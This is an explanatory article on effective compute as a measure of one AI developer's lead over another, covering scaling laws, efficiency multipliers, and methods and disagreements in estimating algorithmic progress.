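# Effective Compute as a Measure of One AI Developer's Lead over Another

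## What is effective compute, and how does it express a lead?

Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer used to train an AI model, adjusted for how efficiently the developer's software turned that computation into capability. A company that trains with half as much computation as its rival, but with methods twice as efficient, has the same effective compute. Forecasters use it to describe how fast AI is advancing, and some AI companies refer to it in their safety policies. Policy writers also use it, or the unadjusted amount of computation, to describe how far one developer or country is ahead of another.

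### Training compute, loss and the scaling curve

Developers train a language model by running a large amount of text through a neural network and adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts well what comes next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate gives about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

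Developers track a network's loss during training. The network gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.3, and 100% gives zero. The test loss is the average loss over text kept out of training, and lower is better.

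Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes and found that the test loss falls with training compute $C$ in a very regular way:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

The constant $C_0$ depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is so small that doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take twenty doublings, a factor of about a million. The relation held over eight factors of ten in compute, though Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten eventually, since loss cannot fall to zero. The relation also applies only if the developer picks the right size of network for each compute budget and has enough text to train on.

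A line like this, from compute to loss or to some other test score, is a scaling curve. Each training recipe has its own.

### Better software moves the curve to the left

When a research team improves its recipe, perhaps with cleaner data or a better way of adjusting the parameters, it needs less training compute to reach any given capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, shows this in its newsletter on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a factor of ten, and capability on the vertical axis. Each recipe is a rising line, and the improvement shifts the line to the left.

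The size of that shift is the efficiency multiplier, $M$, which is how many times more compute the old recipe would need for the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* when they call one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. "Software" here means everything apart from hardware that affects what a given amount of training compute achieves, including the network's architecture, the training methods and the data. Many writers say "algorithmic progress" instead, but Epoch AI's newsletter post says that term is probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gain.

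*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formally compares an old training algorithm with a new one by defining a function $f$ such that the new algorithm with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. The multiplier is the value of $f$ at one stated amount of compute. If $f$ equals 2 at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the new algorithm needs only $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP to match the old one. When the two scaling curves are parallel, as the simplest treatments assume, $f$ is the same at every amount of compute.

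The same shift also has an upward reading. A developer who keeps the compute at $C$ and switches to the better recipe gets a better model, one for which the old recipe would have needed $M$ times as much compute. That larger, hypothetical amount is the effective compute:

$$E = M \times C$$

If the old recipe follows the power law above, with a loss of $(C_0/C)^{0.05}$, a recipe whose curve lies parallel and to the left has a loss of $(C_0/(M C))^{0.05}$. The loss depends only on the product of $M$ and $C$, so doubling either one has the same effect.

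It also shows how sensitive effective compute is to small errors in measuring a model's loss. On a curve this flat, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a 22% difference in compute.

### Twice as efficient as what?

A multiplier of 2 has meaning only relative to specified reference software, the fixed recipe used for comparison. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early published use of the idea, uses reference software from 2012. Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute it would have taken to "scale up" 2012 models to 2018 capabilities. They defined scaling up as adding compute, along with the extra parameters and data that go with it, and doing some tuning, but nothing more clever. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped that question because nobody could observe the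 answer.

The comparison must also specify how to measure "the same result". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives an example of a complete statement: four times the effective compute, relative to GPT-4's test loss. The multiplier depends on the measure. A forum post, *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, imagines a developer who improves its data by adding synthetic text, most of it computer code. The gain is large if measured by the compute needed to score 50% on a coding test and probably smaller if measured by the compute needed to score 50% on a general-knowledge test, though both measurements are valid.

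Effective compute sometimes has no meaningful value. The author of the post points out that no amount of extra compute would have taught GPT-3, a text model, to handle images. On a test that includes images, GPT-3's recipe would need infinite compute, and every later recipe that can handle images would have an infinite multiplier. The author reasonably calls that silly. The definition works only for results that the reference software could reach with enough FLOP.

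Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so it looks like a large $M$. But the saving depends on the stronger model already existing. Epoch AI's post notes that if the largest run so far used $10^{25}$ FLOP, distillation lets developers reach that run's capability again with less compute, but doesn't let anyone reach a higher capability with $10^{25}$ FLOP. A follower that distils the leader's model may therefore show a large multiplier that it would not have if it had to reach that capability first.

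### Developer A and developer B

An effective-compute lead is the ratio of one developer's effective compute to another's, measured against the same reference software. Suppose developer A trains its model with $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP and developer B trains its model with $1\times10^{26}$ FLOP. A also has better software, which needs half as much compute as B's to reach any given result.

If B's software is the reference, B's multiplier is 1 by definition and A's is 2. A's effective compute is $6\times10^{26}$ FLOP and B's is $1\times10^{26}$, so A leads by a factor of 6. B would need six times as much training compute to match A's model with its current software.

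The reference doesn't have to be B's software. The next table repeats the calculation with A's software as the reference, and then with an older recipe that needs five times as much compute as B's.

| Reference software | A's multiplier | B's multiplier | A's effective compute (FLOP) | B's effective compute (FLOP) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's | 2 | 1 | $6\times10^{26}$ | $1\times10^{26}$ | 6 |
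| A's | 1 | 0.5 | $3\times10^{26}$ | $5\times10^{25}$ | 6 |
| Older recipe | 10 | 5 | $3\times10^{27}$ | $5\times10^{26}$ | 6 |

In this example, changing the reference changes each developer's effective compute by a factor of ten, but the ratio between them stays the same because the example assumes parallel curves. So an effective-compute figure for a single developer means little without its reference, but the lead doesn't change with the reference as long as both developers switch to the same one.

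Companies' multipliers can't be compared directly if each company picks its own reference. Suppose A advertises a multiplier of 10 against a 2023 recipe, and B advertises 5 against a 2024 recipe that is four times as efficient as the 2023 one. B's multiplier against A's reference is 20, so B's software is twice as efficient as A's, even though its advertised multiplier is half as large.

Because the scaling curve involves repeated multiplication, people usually state large ratios as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or as doublings. A factor of 6 is 0.78 orders of magnitude, or 2.6 doublings. Forecasts can be much larger. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute will grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research inside a company.

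Logarithms also make it easy to separate a lead into its parts. A's lead of 6 is a factor of 3 from training compute, the hardware part, times a factor of 2 from software. In orders of magnitude that is 0.48 plus 0.30, so about three fifths of the lead comes from compute. A's lead would drop to 3 if B learned A's software methods, or to 2 if B instead tripled its compute.

### Counting chips instead of operations

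"The hardware part" is a slightly loose name for the factor of 3, because a FLOP count measures operations, not chips. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so they perform fewer operations than their theoretical speed allows. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days. At their theoretical speed, the chips would have performed about $1.6\times10^{24}$ operations, but the run used about a fifth of that. Chips also do 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit arithmetic, so the same FLOP count can take fewer chips if the run uses 8-bit arithmetic.

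*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* offers a second way to split effective compute. It lists six things that can put one developer ahead: the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the length of the training run, how fully the run uses the chips, the quality of the algorithms and the quality of the data. The usual split groups the first four as training compute and the last two as algorithms and data. The alternative groups the first three as hardware resources, measured in chip-hours adjusted for chip speed, and the last three as hardware requirements, the chip-hours needed to reach a given result. Hardware requirements fall when a developer keeps its chips busier as well as when it improves its algorithms or data.

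Suppose A and B both train for 100 days on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If A gets 45% of that theoretical speed and B gets 30%, A's run of 3 × 10^26 operations takes about 78,000 chips and B's run of 10^26 takes about 39,000. A's sixfold lead in effective compute then comes from having 2 times as many chips, using them 1.5 times as well, and having software that is 2 times as efficient. Because of the last two factors, A needs only a third as many chips as B to reach the same effective compute. Better use of chips explains part of A's threefold lead in physical compute, which would be twofold if A used its chips only as well as B does. On a log scale, that part is a bit over a third.

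 The factor of 3 in training compute was 2 from having more chips and 1.5 from using them better.

The hardware split is more useful when chips or money are the limit. Chips make up most of the cost of a training run, and a developer that cannot buy more wants to know how much more it could get out of the ones it has. This split also suits questions about export controls, which limit a country's stock of chips but not how efficiently its engineers use them. The split by FLOP suits comparisons between recipes and laws based on operation counts, such as the European Union's AI Act, which has a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

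### Why people want the number

Much of the interest in leads comes from people who worry about AI safety. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour and studying how to keep it under control take staff, chips and time, and a developer in a race may feel it has none to spare. A developer that knew how far ahead it was could use part of its lead for this work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a plan in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a lead of one to twelve months, after which a competitor overtakes, and does not expect this to be enough for a high degree of safety.

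Those plans measure a lead in months, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* measures it in compute. It estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute and that proposed safety rules would cost 1–2% of a training run. Even with those rules, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times bigger than China's best. The calculation uses raw compute, on the view that software advances spread between the two countries too quickly to matter much.

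With effective compute, the same calculation works even when developers' software differs. If A gave up 2% of its training compute for safety work, its lead over B would fall from 6 times to about 5.9 times. Giving up half would reduce the lead to 3 times, and giving up five sixths would make the two equal. The calculation holds only for a single moment, because B keeps training while A does its safety work. To do it, A also needs to know B's compute and multiplier.

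### The case for the unit

Developer A might have three times as much compute as developer B and software that scores, say, four points higher on a benchmark, but those two advantages cannot be added. Hernandez and Brown complained that AI researchers report progress in units that cannot be compared, and that even in a single unit, a five-point gain can be modest or remarkable depending on the starting point. Effective compute puts better software on the same scale as more hardware by converting each software gain into the compute it saves. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018 by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper because the 25-fold figure came from image recognition, while the largest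 training runs were for other tasks.

Growth rates can be combined, just as amounts can. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, software progress alone doubles effective compute every 12 months, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). If training compute also doubles every six months, effective compute doubles every four months.

A developer can also track effective compute while a model is still training. Loss is available throughout the run, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss much later. A company that has plotted the scaling curve of its reference software can find the current loss on that curve and read off how much compute the reference software would have needed to reach it. Benchmarks are less convenient for this because their scores can jump suddenly.

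*Training Compute Thresholds* found effective compute most suitable for use inside companies, for instance to decide when a safety policy calls for new tests. It suggested that the unit could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if there were agreed methods of measuring it. No such methods existed when the paper came out in 2024, and it advised regulators not to use effective compute yet, because outsiders lack the access to check a company's figure and publishing the figure might reveal how good the company's algorithms are.

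## How is an efficiency multiplier measured?

An efficiency multiplier compares the compute used in an actual training run with the compute the reference software would need to match its result. Usually nobody has carried out that second run, so researchers have mostly estimated its compute in one of three ways. They retrain old and new models until both reach the same score, fit one equation to many published models, or change a single part of a training recipe and keep everything else fixed.

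### Retraining to a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation newer networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs from a benchmark called ImageNet. AlexNet reaches 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the correct label is among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet and fourteen later networks from public code, changing few settings, and got figures for a fifteenth later network, EfficientNet, from its developers. For each network, they counted the training operations it needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

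The count is a product:

$$C = 3 \times (\text{FLOP per image}) \times (\text{images per pass}) \times (\text{passes})$$

Training compute is the FLOP per image, times 3, times the 1.28 million images in the training set, times the number of passes through that set. The 3 is there because running an image through the network takes one unit of work and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about two more. AlexNet takes 0.77 billion FLOP per image and needed 90 passes, for a total of $2.7\times10^{17}$ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0 takes 0.39 billion and needed 4 passes, for a total of $6.0\times10^{15}$ FLOP, which is 44 times less.

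The networks below each set a new record for the least compute. The dates come from OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did the work.

| Network | Date | FLOP per image | Passes | FLOP to match AlexNet | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 billion | 90 | $2.7\times10^{17}$ | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 billion | 8 | $6.1\times10^{16}$ | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.57 billion | 11 | $2.4\times10^{16}$ | 11 |
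| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.14 billion | 24 | $1.3\times10^{16}$ | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 billion | 20 | $1.1\times10^{16}$ | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 billion | 4 | $6.0\times10^{15}$ | 44 |

GoogLeNet uses more compute per image than AlexNet but trains in far fewer passes over the data, while ShuffleNet saves mostly on compute per image. A 44-fold reduction is about five and a half halvings, so over seven years the compute needed halved every 15 or 16 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months. Chips that followed Moore's law, doubling every two years, would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

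This trend tracks only the networks that held the record. Ten of the sixteen never did, and two of those ten, VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet.

Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. The Transformer, a 2017 translation model, needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, to match its English-to-French translation quality. Hernandez and Brown calculated this without retraining anything. Seq2Seq had used $4.0\times10^{19}$ FLOP, and the Transformer reached its level about 20% of the way through a run of $3.3\times10^{18}$. They also found an 8-fold saving in one year for the game of Go and a 5-fold saving in about two months for the video game Dota 2. Each of those came from one research group improving its own system, so they warned against reading them as rates for a whole field.

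### From 44 times to 7.5 million

Hernandez and Brown's 7.5-million-fold estimate multiplies a 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain. The efficiency gain comes from ShuffleNet v2, because EfficientNet came out a year too late. Six years of Moore's law account for a factor of 8 in the compute growth, which leaves almost 40,000 for bigger budgets and more chips working in parallel. Compute contributed 5.5 orders of magnitude to the estimate, and software contributed 1.4.

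Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for the largest experiments, because translation had improved faster than image recognition and because their method doesn't count the software improvements that first made a result possible. AlexNet's multiplier in the table is 1, even though it beat everything before it, because counting starts only once somebody has reached the target. They guessed that a scaled-up version of an early game-playing system could have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion, to play Go at its level. They suggested that new capabilities might hide efficiency gains of 100-fold or more. An extra factor of 100 would turn 7.5 million into 750 million, so the estimate is better read as a rough lower figure than as a measurement.

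### What can go wrong in a retraining

Small choices in the experiment change the measured multiplier a lot. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, almost its final score, after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

The newer networks' training settings matter even more. Training code normally adjusts a network's parameters by large amounts at first and smaller amounts later. With the standard schedule, many newer networks matched AlexNet at the 31st pass, when the schedule cut the size of the adjustments tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual decline, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 and hardly changed the networks' final accuracy. This minor change affected the measurement nearly as much as GoogLeNet did.

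The method also needs working code for every network and enough compute to train them all. Meeting these requirements is inexpensive for image networks from the 2010s but infeasible for the largest language models, whose developers often publish few details of their training.

### An easier or harder target changes the answer

Suppose an old recipe reaches 60% accuracy with 1 unit of compute and 80% with 100 units, then levels off just below 85%. A new recipe reaches 60% with half a unit, 80% with 10 units and 85% with 40. The new recipe's multiplier is correctly measured as 2 at the 60% target, 10 at 80% and infinite at 85%.

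Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an early model can generally reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so software accounts for little of the measured improvement. If the target is hard, no amount of compute may be enough for the early model to reach it, and then nearly all of the improvement is attributed to software.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given ImageNet accuracy halves. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess. AlexNet scores about 63% on that measure.

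| Target accuracy (top-1) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months (about 20 days) |

The halving time changes slowly up to 84% and then falls sharply. The best networks of the time reached about 87% without extra training data, so the last row is roughly at the frontier of that period.

Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same thing. They repeated their measurement with a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and got a halving time of 17 months, against 16 for AlexNet's accuracy. They found this reassuring, but Erdil and Besiroglu's table suggests that it was weak evidence, because two targets well below the frontier can give nearly the same rate even if the rate close to the frontier is different.

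Language models show the same problem, though the pattern is less clear. Ho and colleagues compared the compute used by three earlier models, Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, with the compute used by later models that matched them. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. Gopher is the hardest target but gives the middle rate, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences. Part of the problem is that few later models have both a comparable score and a known amount of compute.

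This matters for comparing developers because a claim that one leads another is about the newest results, where the multiplier is most sensitive to the exact target score chosen.

### Fitting one equation to many published models

A statistical fit uses models at every level of performance, so it doesn't require picking a target. Erdil and Besiroglu collected 124 image models with their ImageNet accuracy, training compute, amount of training data and year of publication. They then fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, data and year. If a 2020 model beats a 2015 model by more than its extra compute and data can explain, the fit attributes the remainder to the year. The year stands in for better software, which nobody can measure directly.

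One paper found that software doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval is very wide, ranging from an 8-fold gain each year to a 1.4-fold gain.

Nine months is also much shorter than the 16 that Hernandez and Brown found on the same benchmark. Tuning is a likelier reason for the gap than the two that Erdil and Besiroglu give. As Hernandez and Brown note, only AlexNet had been carefully tuned to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and tuning the newer networks for that target would have made their savings larger. Erdil and Besiroglu instead blame AlexNet's low accuracy as a target, but they still get 7.7 months at a target of 60%, which is even lower than AlexNet's score. They also suggest that old networks retrained with modern code benefit from newer software libraries. This can't explain much, since a faster library changes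 how quickly a chip performs operations, not how many operations the network needs. It would matter only for the models whose compute they estimated from chip-hours and an assumed rate of use.

### The augmented scaling law for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

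Here $L$ is the loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because text is never completely predictable. The term with $N$ is the loss from too small a network, and the term with $D$ is the loss from too little training text. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe one recipe at one point in time.

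To let software improve, Ho and colleagues replaced the real parameters and data with "effective" amounts that grow every year, even if the real amounts stay the same:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{(\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha)(Y-Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{(\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta)(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the year a model came out and $Y_0$ is a reference year. Putting these into the scaling law gives the augmented version:

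$$L = E + A\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha} + B\,D_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

So a model from a later year has a lower loss than an earlier model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and the two "year" coefficients set how much lower.

The doubling time for effective data, $T_D$, is the time after which $D_{\text{eff}}$ is twice $D$. Setting the exponential equal to 2 and solving gives

$$T_D = \frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2$$

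and the same step for parameters gives $T_N = (\alpha/\alpha_{\text{year}})\ln 2$. Training compute is about $6ND$, so effective compute is about $6N_{\text{eff}}D_{\text{eff}}$ and its growth rate is the sum of the other two:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

For data, the fitted values are $\beta = 0.040$ and $\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.036$, so effective data doubles about every 9.2 months. For parameters, $\alpha = 0.068$ and $\alpha_{\text{year}} = 0.004$, so effective parameters double about every 12 years. Together, these make effective compute double about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit many times on resampled data and reported a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

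The fit determines the combined rate of progress much better than its two parts. Neither year coefficient is clearly different from zero on its own, and when one comes out higher in a resampled fit, the other comes out lower. The fit therefore doesn't support the conclusion that nearly all the progress came from better use of data.

### How far to trust the fit

Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models that they or others had tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Only 231 had a known size, amount of training data, date and test score. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and chose one that did about as well as the best. The ten best versions together give a doubling time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

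Small differences in a doubling time lead to very large differences in the total gain over a decade. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to get a 22,000-fold software gain between 2014 and 2023. Multiplying this by a roughly million-fold rise in physical compute gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. But the ends of their main interval for the doubling time would give software gains of about 190-fold and about 17-million-fold over those nine years. They also point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

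A more basic weakness is that newer models are also bigger, which makes it hard to tell the effect of the year from the effect of compute. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) sharpens this objection by observing that part of a developer's software quality is missing from the data and that developers choose their compute partly because of it. If teams with better methods also do bigger runs in any given year, the fit attributes to compute some of what the methods achieved. Each doubling of compute then seems to improve performance more than it does, so the software gain looks like fewer doublings and the estimate of software progress comes out too low. If teams with better methods do smaller runs, the estimate comes out too high.

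The equation also assumes that software multiplies effective parameters and data by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the models left out of the fit almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether the assumption is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some existing estimates by close to a factor of ten.

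Papers also differ in how they split text into tokens and prepare the test data. Models have come to read longer stretches of preceding text, which by itself lowers the loss. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that this may account for a yearly improvement 10–60% as large as the one they attribute to software. They also can't separate better data from better use of data, but effective compute as defined here doesn't require that, since software includes both.

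### Changing one thing at a time

A fit over a decade of models can't tell anyone what a particular technique is worth. For that, researchers compare a recipe with and without the technique and express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain. The name comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who define it in four steps:

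1. Train a model with compute $C$ and without the technique, and measure its score.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute and with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to reach that second score.
4. Divide: the gain is $C'/C$.

If a model trained with a technique does as well as one trained without it on five times the compute, the efficiency multiplier for that single change is 5. The reference software is the unchanged recipe.

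When the technique changes the training run itself, it's often easier to hold the score fixed and compare the compute needed to reach it. Suppose a small language model reaches a loss of 3.0 after $10^{16}$ FLOP. A researcher swaps its activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, and keeps everything else the same, including the data, the network's size and the test. The new version reaches 3.0 after $8\times10^{15}$ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is $10/8 = 1.25$, and the researcher can be fairly sure it came from the activation function.

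*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT, used this design to test changes to activation functions, the way the network keeps track of word order, and several other components of a small language model. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7, but making all the changes together, along with the switch from an older type of network, gave 7.9. Two changes may fix the same weakness, and a developer that makes both benefits from the fix only once. Multiplying the published gains of every technique a developer is known to use will therefore tend to overstate its multiplier.

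A controlled comparison is reliable only if its baseline is well tuned. Researchers long thought that SGD, an older method of adjusting a network's parameters, was much worse than a newer one called Adam for training modern language models. Later work found only a small gap when SGD had the right settings. A poorly tuned baseline makes a new technique look better than it is, but finding the best settings for every old recipe at every size would cost more than most research groups can spend.

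### When nobody can run the experiment

Many compute-equivalent gains are estimated from published scores instead of new experiments, and these estimates are much rougher. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain was more than 20. The exact gain is unknown because no published model without the tools has exactly the same score as Toolformer.

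The multiplier also depends on the test. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human examples and preferences to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 3,900-fold on following instructions, more than 130-fold on some other language tests, and none on many others. They note that additional training compute tends to help across tasks, while a technique like this is often useful only for certain ones.

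*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an uncontrolled comparison can overstate an efficiency multiplier. The paper estimates the efficiency gain from the mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. DeepSeek used that design for DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose performance was comparable or worse, took 30.84 million, about 11 times as many. But the companies used different chips, DeepSeek had made several other improvements, and the two models learned from different data. Sanderson and colleagues preferred an estimate of about 7, from an experiment that compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one at the same FLOP per token.

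The three methods can give very different multipliers for the same technique, as they do for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Hernandez and Brown's translation comparison gives 61 against the 2014 system and 9 against a stronger one from 2016. Sanderson and colleagues compared it with other translation systems in the paper that introduced it and settled on 20 to 50. Ho and colleagues added a term for the Transformer to their fit and got 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The tests and the older systems differ, so these estimates measure somewhat different things, and none of them is the single correct value for the Transformer.

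### Why none of this gives a company's multiplier

A field-wide rate of progress gives a company's multiplier only if the company has improved at the field's pace, which a company with an unusual lead has not. More recent data has the same limitation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, far above the roughly threefold gain that Ho and colleagues found, but this is also a rate across many developers' models.

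It is hard to estimate a company's multiplier from how far its model's loss falls below the fit's prediction. Scaling curves are so flat that a loss 5% below the prediction would make the company's software seem 2.8 times as efficient as the average, and preparing the test text differently could produce much of that 5%. The fit also needs the model's size and amount of training data, which the leading companies often don't publish.

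Outsiders can't use retraining or controlled comparison to measure a company's multiplier because both methods need the company's recipe. An outsider can measure how much a published technique improves efficiency, but can't tell which unpublished techniques a company has combined with it, or how much their effects overlap. To measure two companies' multipliers properly, someone with access to both companies' code and data would have to train models with each company's recipe and with a shared reference recipe until all the models reached the same loss on the same text.

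## Why do published estimates of efficiency progress disagree so widely?

Since 2025, published estimates of how fast AI software is improving have ranged from about 2.5 to about 60 times a year. A rate of 3 times a year means that a given result takes a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. Over two years, software becomes 9 times as efficient at a rate of 3 and 3,600 times as efficient at a rate of 60.

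### The estimates side by side

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and compared it with training compute, which gave efficiency growth of about 6 times a year. A 2024 study of language models, also led by Ho, found about 3 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the prices companies charge for running models. MIRI looked for the models that reached each score with the least compute.

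Other figures are judgements or averages. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI surveyed the published work in a newsletter post and gave a best guess of 10. Tadepalli (2026) averaged four earlier estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to get the newest figure, about 2.5.

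| Source | Gain per year | Interval | Evidence and period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50, across three model families | Benchmark scores and training compute, 2023–2025 | Fitted line from compute to capability |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) | Time horizons and compute, 2019–2025 | Statistical model |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%), on one benchmark | Prices of running open models, April 2024 to November 2025 | Price trend at a fixed score, less hardware gains |
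| Amodei | 4 | None given | None given, 2025 | Guess |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 | Training compute and benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | Lines through the least-compute models |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | Published estimates | Judgement |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) | Four published estimates, 2012–2025 | Weighted average |

A rate of 5 lies inside every interval in the table, so the sources conflict less than their headline figures do. The intervals also mean different things. MIRI's and Epoch AI's express the authors' degrees of belief, while the one for *A Rosetta Stone* reflects how much the answer changes with the choice of model family. After an update to the data, Epoch AI widened the interval around the 2024 estimate, which now runs from 1.5 to 64.

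Few of these estimates provide much information about post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute they spend on it. The only yearly figure for post-training alone in Epoch AI's survey is a threefold gain, from Anthropic's safety policy, which describes it as an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The estimate of 6 relies on the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model. A single score is useful because two models released years apart often have no informative test in common. Old models score near zero on new tests, and new models score near the maximum on old ones.

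*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

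GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a harder test with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, it predicts 6% and 61%. The same gap in capability produces a 10-point difference in scores on the first test and a 55-point difference on the second.

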